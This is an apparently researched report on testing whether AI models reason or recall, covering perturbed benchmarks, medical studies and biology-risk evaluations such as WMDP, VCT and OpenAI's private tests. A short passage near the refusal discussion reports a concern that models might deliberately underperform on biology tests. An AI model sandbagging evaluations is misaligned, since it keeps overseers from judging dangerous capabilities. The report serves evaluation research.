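If the man weighs 90 kg and the block 50 kg, he lands at about 6.3 meters per second. A model that had memorized the old answer would still give 4.5, but one that had memorized the steps would get the new answer right, even though reproducing a learned procedure is also recall. Changing the numbers or the wording therefore detects only the crudest kind of recall, which is repeating a memorized answer.

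In the best-known study of this type, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school math problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one version to the next and were usually lower than on the original problems. The researchers also tried adding a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. This cut scores by up to 65%. The models tested are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

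New numbers can also make a problem harder. A solver who fully understands a pulley problem is still more likely to make an arithmetic mistake with masses of 87.3 kg and 61.9 kg than with 80 kg and 60 kg.

### Changing the rules

If the pulley is instead stiff and turns 400 joules into heat, the energy of motion falls from 1,400 joules to 1,000, and the man lands at about 3.8 meters per second. A model that follows the usual steps will output 4.5, so changing a rule can reveal a recalled procedure as well as a recalled answer.

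Wu and colleagues made this approach well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was addition in base nine, where 35 + 46 is 82, not 81. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at ordinary addition and much worse in base nine. The researchers also asked easy questions to check that the model understood the new rule, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that it had misread the instructions.

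*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical test based on the Einstellung effect, which had misled many chess players. Each of its 100 questions suggests a familiar response but includes a detail that makes it wrong. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. In response to another, about an amputated limb and a doubtful blood pressure reading, OpenAI's o1 wrote that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead.

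Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%. The doctors' scores show that the questions were hard for people too. But the questions had no ordinary versions for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the mistakes the twist caused. The models and the doctors also failed on partly different questions. There were 20 questions out of the 100 that most of the doctors missed, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those right.

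### Removing the correct option

In a multiple-choice exam, a solver may only need to recognize the right answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 questions from a standard medical test with "None of the other answers." A clinician checked the altered questions, and the study kept the 68 in which the new option was clearly correct. Six models answered both versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29.

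Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. Llama's result suggests that it didn't work out most of its original answers. It seems to have often picked whichever option looked most like an answer to that kind of question. The two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less accuracy.

However, the test doesn't neatly separate recall from reasoning. A model that had memorized the question and its answer would choose "None" when that answer was missing, and so get full marks by recall alone. The new version may also be harder for a good reasoner. Someone who thinks one treatment is best and another acceptable will easily choose the first, but when it is removed, they have to decide whether the second is good enough. No doctors took the two versions, so we don't know how far their scores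 would have fallen.

### Measuring the drop

Most of these methods compare an original question with an altered one. If a test has n matched pairs, the results can be summed up as a novelty drop:

D = (b − c)/n

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model gets only the original right, and c is the number in which it gets only the altered form right. Suppose a model takes 200 pairs with these results:

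| | Altered form right | Altered form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 110 | 50 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 30 |

D is (50 − 10)/200 = 0.20, the difference between the two scores of 80% and 60%. Counting pairs also lets the tester estimate the uncertainty in D. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which is √(60 − 8)/200, or about 0.036. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.07 and a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.27, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

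The model's drop of 0.20 may still have nothing to do with recall, because the altered questions may be harder. Human experts therefore have to answer both the original and altered questions too. If specialists drop by 0.15 on the same pairs, the model's extra drop is only 0.05. If the margin on each drop is about 0.07, the margin on the difference is about √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10, so the model may be no more dependent on familiar questions than the specialists are. If the specialists drop by only 0.02, the model's extra drop of 0.18 is well outside the margin and needs an explanation other than difficulty.

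Without the specialists' scores, a drop of 0.20 would look like proof that the model was only reciting, and the developer might wrongly discount the model's high score.

Unlike models that start a new session for each question, people remember the first form when they see the second. The easiest solution is to divide the specialists into two groups and show each group a different form from every pair. That gives the average drop, but not b and c for any one person.

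Testers should report both scores alongside D, because a model that scores 30% on both forms shows no drop but has little ability. A small drop with high scores is more impressive, but only if the problem was changed enough that copying the old solution would fail.

### Hiding the question

A tester can also show a model the answer options without the question. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tried this with 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and every model did far better than chance. GPT-5 got 56% right on a set of school science questions.

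Some of this success comes from badly written options. In one question about what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Google model chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly.

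More often, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts about the options, ruling out false ones or guessing what the question must have been. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. Guessing the question correctly takes knowledge and some skill. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning in this study passed several checks, such as mentioning clues that the researchers had planted.

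The same problem affects WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct for 42% of the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models only the answer options for all 1,273 biology questions, and each model got between 50% and 55% right. All three were right on 405 questions (32%), compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently at random. Leaked questions can't easily explain these results either, since the training data for one of the models reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

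A model that the researchers trained themselves scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the other 868. They also trained a version on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology, and it scored 49% and 35%. On both sets, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. If test-taking tricks alone were enough to answer the 405 questions, removing those documents should have made little difference. The 405 questions therefore seem to be partly a test of biology, or perhaps they are just easier than the other 868.

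*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, also distinguishes the two cases. Models did much better on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on those where they had relied on a shortcut. Removing every question a model can answer from the options would therefore discard some good questions. The remaining questions may still test only recall, like the one about the enzyme's temperature.

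### Sorting questions by what they demand

Testers who don't want to alter the questions can sort them by whether they need mostly knowledge or mostly reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to do this using questions that experts had labeled, then ran it on 11 biomedical tests. The program classed only 32.8% of the questions as needing mostly reasoning. All the models did worse on those: DeepSeek-R1 got 75.3% of the knowledge questions right and 64.3% of the reasoning ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 77.0% and 68.9%.

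The program sorts questions only roughly. On a test with equal numbers of recall and reasoning questions, its labels matched the experts' 81% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that only counted words. A doctor who labeled the same questions matched the experts 79% of the time, so people also disagree about how to label some questions.

Sorting errors make the gap look smaller than it is. On questions from outside the original set, the program and a doctor agreed 85% of the time. Suppose 15% of the questions in each pile belong in the other, and let K and R be a model's true scores on knowledge and reasoning questions. The model will then score 0.85K + 0.15R on the knowledge pile and 0.15K + 0.85R on the reasoning pile, a difference of 0.7(K − R). DeepSeek-R1's measured gap of 11 points would therefore mean a true gap of about 16. This assumes the doctor's labels are right and the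 misplaced questions are typical of their kind.

Even a 16-point gap wouldn't show that the model was reciting, because reasoning questions may be harder for everyone. Thapa and colleagues didn't test doctors on them.

The gap also depends on the question format. In *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, models trained to reason had a gap of only about 2 points on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, compared with 5.5 for other models. When the models had to write their own answers, the gap was above 7 points for both types. Perhaps reasoning models have a smaller gap on multiple-choice questions because they can test each option against the case.

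Thapa and colleagues also began each model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, as if the model had written them, and let it continue. The score of MedReason, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's hardly changed. Recovering from a wrong start suggests that a model is doing more than completing a familiar pattern, although it might just remember the right answer strongly enough to ignore the wrong one.

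ADeLe rates test questions on 18 scales instead of sorting them into two piles. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate over 16,000 questions from 0 to 5 or more on demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. One scale, atypicality, measures how unusual a question is, because a model is more likely to have memorized a common one. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess. The PCR temperature question would presumably rate low on logical reasoning and atypicality, and the odd specimen question higher on both.

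A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Testers can predict whether the model will get a new question right by comparing its abilities with the question's demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. How good that is depends on how often the model succeeds, since always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of the questions right.

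Among the 15 models tested, larger ones had more knowledge, while training in step-by-step reasoning mostly improved logic, abstraction and similar abilities. So knowledge and reasoning can vary more independently in models than they usually do in students. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers could use ADeLe's ratings to check whether a test described as expert-level demands a lot of knowledge but hardly any reasoning. The ratings can't show how a model reached a particular answer, because that also depends on whether it had seen the question before.

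### How well do models handle medical judgment?

Script concordance tests, which ask how one new fact should change a diagnosis or treatment, are harder to pass by recall. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, who gave 750 of these questions to ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and fully trained doctors.

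Models trained to reason chose the strongest answers too often and too rarely answered that a new fact changed nothing. The marking scheme penalises such errors heavily. In the invented example about a clot in the lung, "less likely" earned full marks and "much less likely" only 0.17, though both answers lower the likelihood. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how the models used the scale. Marking only the direction of each answer would help to separate exaggeration from misunderstanding. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually does better on medical tests.

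An April 2026 study in *Science* found that o1 outperformed doctors at several diagnostic tasks, including some with real emergency patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases with their answers, so o1 may have seen some of them in training, but that wouldn't explain its success with the emergency patients.

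Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes the other study, which tested 21 models. Technology Networks reports that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but they were poor at listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests earlier on. The journal's cases are long and detailed, which may be why o1 did well on them. The two studies also used different models and marking, so the amount of information is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

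In both studies, models did well when someone else had already collected the facts. The models in these medical studies were all weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are more useful for identifying difficult kinds of question than for judging current models.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The clearest way to rule out recall is to set a problem whose answer nobody has found yet. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found one with 512 points, while the previous record was 496. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar Google DeepMind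 system that arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touched a central one. The previous record was 592. The models surely drew on mathematics they had learned, as a human mathematician would, but they can't have recalled answers that nobody had found. Later models may have been trained on those answers, so the same problems no longer rule out recall for them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar on a smaller scale. It puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions, where it must work out the rules and goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, every leading model scored below 1%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark,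 near-perfect with custom adapter*). A tester who had used only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

These results are enough to reject the claim that models only recall, but they don't show that a model can solve every kind of new problem. ARC Prize points out that the games are limited and that the same move always has the same effect. Living cells don't always respond the same way to the same treatment.

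AI agents did much worse in another test that Buntz describes, which gave them six days and $3,000 to do research of their own. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak ideas, and reviewers would have rejected their papers.

One possible explanation is that models do best when they can check their answers easily. FunSearch's evaluator scores every program, and a game responds to every move, so a model can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that work. A model has no comparable way to check whether a research question is worth asking. Inventing a better way to train AI would fall in between, because experiments can measure how good a training method is but take time and money. If this explanation is right, a model's performance depends on how quickly and cheaply it can check an answer, as well as on whether it can check at all.

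The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Different models did different tasks, often with very different budgets, and people hear more about the problems models solve than the ones they don't. A fairer experiment would have one model attempt the same problems with the same budget, half of the time with an automatic checker and half without.

If the explanation holds up, success in mathematics should carry over better to cybersecurity than to laboratory biology. A program can often confirm immediately that an attack has worked, while in laboratory biology someone has to run the next experiment to find out.

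## What do the standard biology risk tests measure?

Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, so developers mostly test their models on biology with written questions. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed these tests at eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The public tests they found most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI also uses two private tests of its own. All five tests describe a situation in words or pictures and ask for an answer, but they cover different parts of expertise.

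### Facts about hazards

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to make. The writers left out the most sensitive information and asked about things close to it, such as an earlier step or a single component.

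WMDP is mostly a test of recall. A question about the temperature at which the PCR enzyme works would suit its format. Li and colleagues built it partly to check whether a developer had removed hazardous knowledge from a model, and recall questions are fine for that. They warned that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A low score is more informative, since a model without the facts probably can't help.

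Few models now get low scores. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models that anyone can download scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. Models can get about half of these questions right from the answer options alone. Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated in June 2025. A test is saturated when scores are too close to the top to separate strong models from stronger ones.

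### Mistakes in published protocols

The research organization FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about a biologist's desk work, including finding facts in papers, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. ProtocolQA is the part most relevant to this report. For each question, FutureHouse took a published laboratory protocol, changed or removed a step, described the bad result and asked what would fix it. For example, a question might lower the copying temperature in a PCR protocol from 72 °C to 42 °C and report a blank gel.

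These are troubleshooting questions, but a solver can sometimes answer them by recalling the original protocol and comparing the two. Ho and Berg doubt that the artificial errors in these protocols resemble the ones people make. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

Models soon did very well on parts of LAB-Bench, and its makers replaced it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to ProtocolQA with 125 questions and no answer options. Its protocols are longer, and some are unpublished. Leading models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower across the whole new suite than on the old one. The software company Benchling dealt with the artificial errors more directly by building a test from real edits that scientists had made to published protocols (*K-Bench*, 2026).

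OpenAI made a harder version of ProtocolQA by removing the multiple-choice options from 108 questions. It gave this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its threshold, so a model has to match a strong expert to reach it.

### Troubleshooting in virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. Virologists who had PhDs or were working toward them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The solver has to pick out all the true ones and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

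A PCR question in this style might describe the blank gel with its blank control and offer six statements to judge, such as "The enzyme may have spoiled" or "Something in the specimen probably caused the failure." Someone who judged five of the six correctly would score zero.

Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen for their specialties, even with internet access. Models surpassed that average long ago. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model. The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, a version designed to be harder to pass with test-taking tricks, so such tricks probably don't explain much of the result.

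VCT tests whether a solver can recognize what kind of failure has occurred and which details matter. It doesn't test whether the solver would notice the failure, because in any troubleshooting question someone else has already done that.

Meta's results show that WMDP can miss differences between models that VCT detects. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions, at 86.4% and 86.3%. On the 101 VCT questions without images, they scored 27.3% and 40.7%.

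### OpenAI's private tests

OpenAI wrote one of its private tests with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The test has 60 four-choice questions. The tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be so obscure to outsiders that finding an answer would require knowing researchers in the field. The troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. The threshold is a consensus baseline of 80%, which OpenAI calculated by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question.

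For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. They had to substantially change several steps of any protocol they adapted from a publication. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in carrying out each protocol, for a total of 156. For example, a question might describe one laboratory's private PCR recipe and a student who left the enzyme on the bench overnight. The questions are not multiple choice. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

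Of the five tests, this one comes closest to the adjustments and small errors of everyday laboratory work. Its protocols are not on the internet, so a model can't have memorized them, but the causes of failure may still be familiar from any laboratory, such as an enzyme spoiling because it was left out overnight.

### How refusals change the scores

OpenAI reported these results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The "refusals left out" column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that every refusal originally counted as wrong.

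| Test | Score | Refusals left out | Refusal-adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge (Gryphon) | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so models sometimes refuse test questions that look dangerous. A refusal earns no marks, so the plain score can understate what a model can do. OpenAI therefore also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct. If S is the plain score and R is the share of questions refused, the adjusted score is S + R. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, which gives S/(1 − R).

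The choice of score changes the result on only one of the four tests, the Gryphon questions. The model got 38 right, got 6 wrong, and refused or sidestepped 16. The threshold was 48, so it would have passed if it had answered 10 of those 16 correctly. It was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, and at that rate it would have gotten about 14 of the 16 right. But the refused questions probably weren't typical, since a model is most likely to refuse the ones that sound most dangerous, and those may be harder.

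The adjusted score is an upper bound on what the model would have scored in that run if it had answered everything, but not on what it could do with better tools or prompts. It is also a bad way to compare models over time. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses none. Its developer then trains it to refuse 30, including 15 that it would have got right. The plain score falls to 35% and the adjusted score rises to 65%, although the model knows as much as before. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to this kind of training.

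A developer can avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse. OpenAI reports results from such a version for its Critical-level tests of biological design, but its results for these four tests come from a model that refuses.

After GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had dropped slightly, and worried that models might be underperforming on purpose. The drop is weak evidence of this, because a small drop could also come from chance or from a change in what the model refuses. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, found a rise of about three points on VCT.

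### Why did the model do better on unpublished protocols?

GPT-6 Astra scored above the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols, but below it on ProtocolQA, which uses public ones. We would expect the opposite from a model that relied on memorized protocols.

Refusals can't explain the ProtocolQA result, because the model falls short even if every refusal counts as correct. Luck with the questions probably can't explain it either. With 108 questions, the margin of error on 41.4% is about 9 points, which puts the top of the range at about 51%. On TroubleshootingBench, the margin is about 8 points, or somewhat more because the questions come in groups of three, which puts the bottom of the range at about 40%. Neither range includes the threshold.

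The thresholds are less reliable. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could have moved it by several points. The ProtocolQA threshold is based on only 19 people.

About 70% of the reversal comes from the drop in the expert threshold, which falls by 17.6 points between ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, from 54% to 36.4%. The model's plain score rises by 7.1 points. That rise is small enough to be due to chance, although it grows to about 14 points if refusals are left out.

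Experts might find TroubleshootingBench harder than ProtocolQA for several reasons. OpenAI describes the errors in ProtocolQA as "egregious" and says those in TroubleshootingBench can be subtle. Experts may also know the published protocols from their own work, whereas another laboratory's unpublished protocol is new to them. Finally, TroubleshootingBench covers virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts answered only questions in their own fields. If they answered every question, a model that has read about all four fields would have an advantage that has little to do with the protocols being unpublished.

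The marking may also have lowered the model's score on ProtocolQA. FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and a question with one best option can have several reasonable answers without the options. For a blank gel, a solver might suggest a longer copying step when the answer key lists a higher temperature. Models tend to suggest several changes at once, so Laurent and colleagues added an instruction in their new version to name only one error. The experts were presumably marked against the same answer key, but they may have lost fewer marks because of it.

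The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because different people wrote and answered the two sets. OpenAI could learn more by giving both sets to the same specialists and asking them to judge whether the model's rejected ProtocolQA answers would have worked, without telling them where the answers came from.

The results count against the simple idea that the model only repeats memorized protocols, but they don't show that it can handle novel cases. The two sets aren't matched pairs, so nobody can use them to calculate how much novelty lowers performance. An unpublished protocol can also fail for a well-known reason.

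### Why do virologists score only 22%?

Virologists answering questions in their own areas averaged only 22.1%, but much of that low score may be due to the all-or-nothing marking. If a question has k statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is p^k. With six statements per question, an expert who judges about 78% of statements correctly would get full credit on about 22% of questions. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% corresponds to about 91% of statements, so the model is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

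Question format can strongly affect scores on Meta's own biology test. Its four models scored between 70% and 77% on 200 questions with one correct answer, and between 29% and 42% on 100 questions with several correct answers. The two groups contain different questions, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

Even so, the specialists got more than a fifth of the statements wrong, if six is typical. The questions may demand more skill than most working virologists have. Or they may depend on obscure knowledge that someone happened to pick up when a particular experiment failed. A specialist who never had that failure wouldn't know the answer, but might still be excellent at the work. Doctors' results vary in much the same way from one case to the next. Some of the answers may also be debatable, in which case the test partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the question.

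A more detailed breakdown of the scores could help distinguish between these explanations, but the average can't. If the questions measure skill, virologists with long and successful laboratory careers should do clearly better than recent graduates. If they measure obscure knowledge, the scores should depend more on which procedures each person has used. If experts still reject an answer after reading the reasoning behind it, the question is probably flawed.

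A high score would still be a concern even if obscure knowledge explained it. A model may have read about far more failed experiments than any one virologist has seen, and that could help a novice whose experiment fails for one of the same reasons. But "outperforms expert virologists" would be a misleading summary. Virologists take VCT without most of the resources they have at work, where they can run another control, check a notebook or ask a colleague. A model doesn't need those resources to take a written test.

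### Is a "tacit" question still tacit?

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that no one has put into words. Under this definition, no written question can test tacit knowledge, because someone must put the relevant knowledge into words to write the answer key.

These questions are better described as tests of what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, things people could say but haven't, like the length of the laser's wire. When a model answers one correctly, it may have found the fact in some forgotten document or inferred it from other facts. It may also have picked the option that looked most likely, especially on the Gryphon questions, which offer only four choices. Unless it guessed, the knowledge was easier to find or infer than the question writers thought.

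The Gryphon results suggest that this happened often. OpenAI and Gryphon designed the questions to require personal contacts or hands-on experience, yet GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 86% of the ones it attempted. The experts' most common answer differed from the answer key on 12 of the 60 questions, and the experts may have been right on some of those.

None of these tests measures physical skill, such as steady pipetting. Ho and Berg accept this but think skeptics overstate its importance, since virologists who discuss the risks don't treat physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They argue that high scores should still shift the views of anyone who believed that tacit knowledge in general would stop novices. Their argument seems right for knowledge that a model can convey in words.

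The tests also leave out most of the messiness of laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which asks models to interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. OpenAI built it because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday results are often ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a gel that would be blank in a test question may, in a real lab, have a faint smear that could be a band.

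### How much are the scores worth?

Ho and Berg rank VCT well above the other two public tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP, as evidence about real risk, because it asks about practical virology that is hard to look up. LAB-Bench covers general biology and relies on published information, and they compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. Their ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and doesn't include OpenAI's private tests. On design alone, TroubleshootingBench belongs near VCT. Its errors are more realistic, but its comparison group of experts is much smaller.

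Even for VCT, they would not conclude from a high score that a model can help a novice. They consider a low score reassuring and a high score ambiguous, much as Li and colleagues do for WMDP.

SecureBio defends written tests as a middle level of evidence. They are stronger but more expensive than theoretical arguments, and weaker than laboratory studies of whether models help people, which cost millions of dollars. A test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. SecureBio compares tests to the test-tube stage of drug development, which comes between a theory of how a drug works and a trial in patients. It also argues that tests can show that a model lacks an ability, provided that the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance.

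SecureBio makes several of these tests, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. The tests are less useful for ruling out abilities in the strongest models, which now pass most of them. GPT-6 Astra missed one of four thresholds, and OpenAI still treated it as High as a precaution. SecureBio concedes that nobody understands well how scores relate to the potential for harm. It hopes to find which tests best predict the results of laboratory studies, so that developers could use those tests as a cheap substitute between studies.

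Meta's use of the tests depends less on that relationship. Its Code World Model scored no higher than models that people could already download, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. This argument can hold even if scores don't measure danger accurately, but only if any dangerous advantage the new model had would have shown up somewhere in the tests.

Saturation also weakens comparisons. OpenAI believes that the Gryphon set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. The model got fewer than half of the TroubleshootingBench questions right, and at most 63.5% with refusals counted as correct, so OpenAI can't mean that the model is near 100%. It may think that many of the remaining questions are faulty or ambiguous, but it doesn't explain why it considers the test close to saturated. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System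 Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026), from late October, still included TroubleshootingBench.

SecureBio thinks saturation is manageable if developers run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to keep a continuous record. It now does this with VCT and VCT-v2.

### What developers leave out

Readers often can't tell what a score means because developers leave out basic details. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which described a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds for concern at five times that baseline. That would be 125%, which can be reached only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't give the range. Some secrecy about dangerous subjects is reasonable, but publishing the range of a score seems unlikely to help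 an attacker.

Differences between versions of a test cause confusion too. OpenAI uses 322 of SecureBio's virology questions under the name "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology." Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes VCT as 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and Meta used 101 without images. A model that reads images badly would score much higher on Meta's version than on OpenAI's. Meta also reports the human score of 22% with a margin of error of zero, although it is an estimate from a small group of experts. Meta's model scored 23.8%, with a margin of about 6 points, so it is unclear whether the model or the experts did better.

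In 2025, researchers proposed a reporting standard called STREAM to deal with such problems, beginning with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test covers and why that matters for the risk, how they ran the model, how they obtained the human baseline, and how the results affected their conclusions.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes much of this information, such as the number of experts, the thresholds, and the scores with and without refusals. But it leaves out who or what marked the open-ended answers and how often two markers would agree. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the model missed the ProtocolQA threshold because its advice was wrong or because it differed from the answer key.

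## How are models tested on problems with no published answer?

Testers can use a laboratory measurement as the answer key. Because it records what happened, they will have fewer arguments about whether a different answer deserved the mark than with a troubleshooting question, where the key is what whoever wrote the question thinks went wrong. If the scientists who took the measurement haven't published it, a model can't have memorized it.

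OpenAI now tests its models with results from experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published. It describes the experiment to the model, asks for a prediction and compares the prediction with the data. Suppose a student has tried the same primers on forty specimens and kept the results in a notebook. A tester could give the model the DNA sequences of all forty and the results for twenty, then ask which of the other twenty produced a band. Biology has no automatic checker like those in mathematics, and a finished experiment is the closest substitute.

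As with private exam questions, a model tested on unpublished data may still draw on what it recalls from other writing, such as a paper on which mutations stop the same primers from sticking. The data are also useful for only a limited time, because scientists usually intend to publish their experiments. OpenAI plans to refresh its datasets, but in October it used the same tests again on GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for the life sciences.

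### Predicting an experiment

OpenAI introduced three of these tests when it assessed GPT-6 Astra for its Critical level in biology, which concerns novel threats. All three use low-risk stand-ins for the work that worries the company:

- *Protein function.* How does changing one building block of a well-studied human protein affect what it does? The data cover 411 such changes. The model sees the measurements for about half of them and predicts the rest.
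- *Cell entry.* Which pairings of a viral protein and an animal protein let a laboratory particle into a cell most easily? The particles can't reproduce.
- *Phage evolution.* A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Scientists let phages and some bacterial DNA evolve together for 30 days, and the model has to predict, day by day, which mutations will appear next.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's best score | Threshold |
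|---|---|---|
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The model missed all three thresholds. OpenAI also tested a version that doesn't refuse, so refusals don't explain this. That version scored best on cell entry and phage evolution but slightly worse on protein function, at 0.35. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 on protein function and 0.43 on cell entry.

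The protein-function score is a statistic called R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error)/(mean squared error from guessing the average)

At 0.40, the model's squared error is 60% of the guesser's, so its typical error is √0.60, or about 77%, as large. At the threshold of 0.60, the typical error would be √0.40, or about 63%, as large. So the model's predictions were about 23% closer than guessing the average, and OpenAI was looking for about 37%. (The published score averages three sets of measurements, so these figures are approximate.)

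For phage evolution, the model assigns a probability to every possible mutation. Each mutation that appears adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the score is the average penalty, 9.40 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 12,000 and 12.58 to about 1 in 290,000. Both are tiny because there are so many possible mutations. With 200,000 candidates, a model that gave them all the same probability would score ln 200,000, or about 12.2. A model can do worse than that if it gives too much probability to the wrong mutations.

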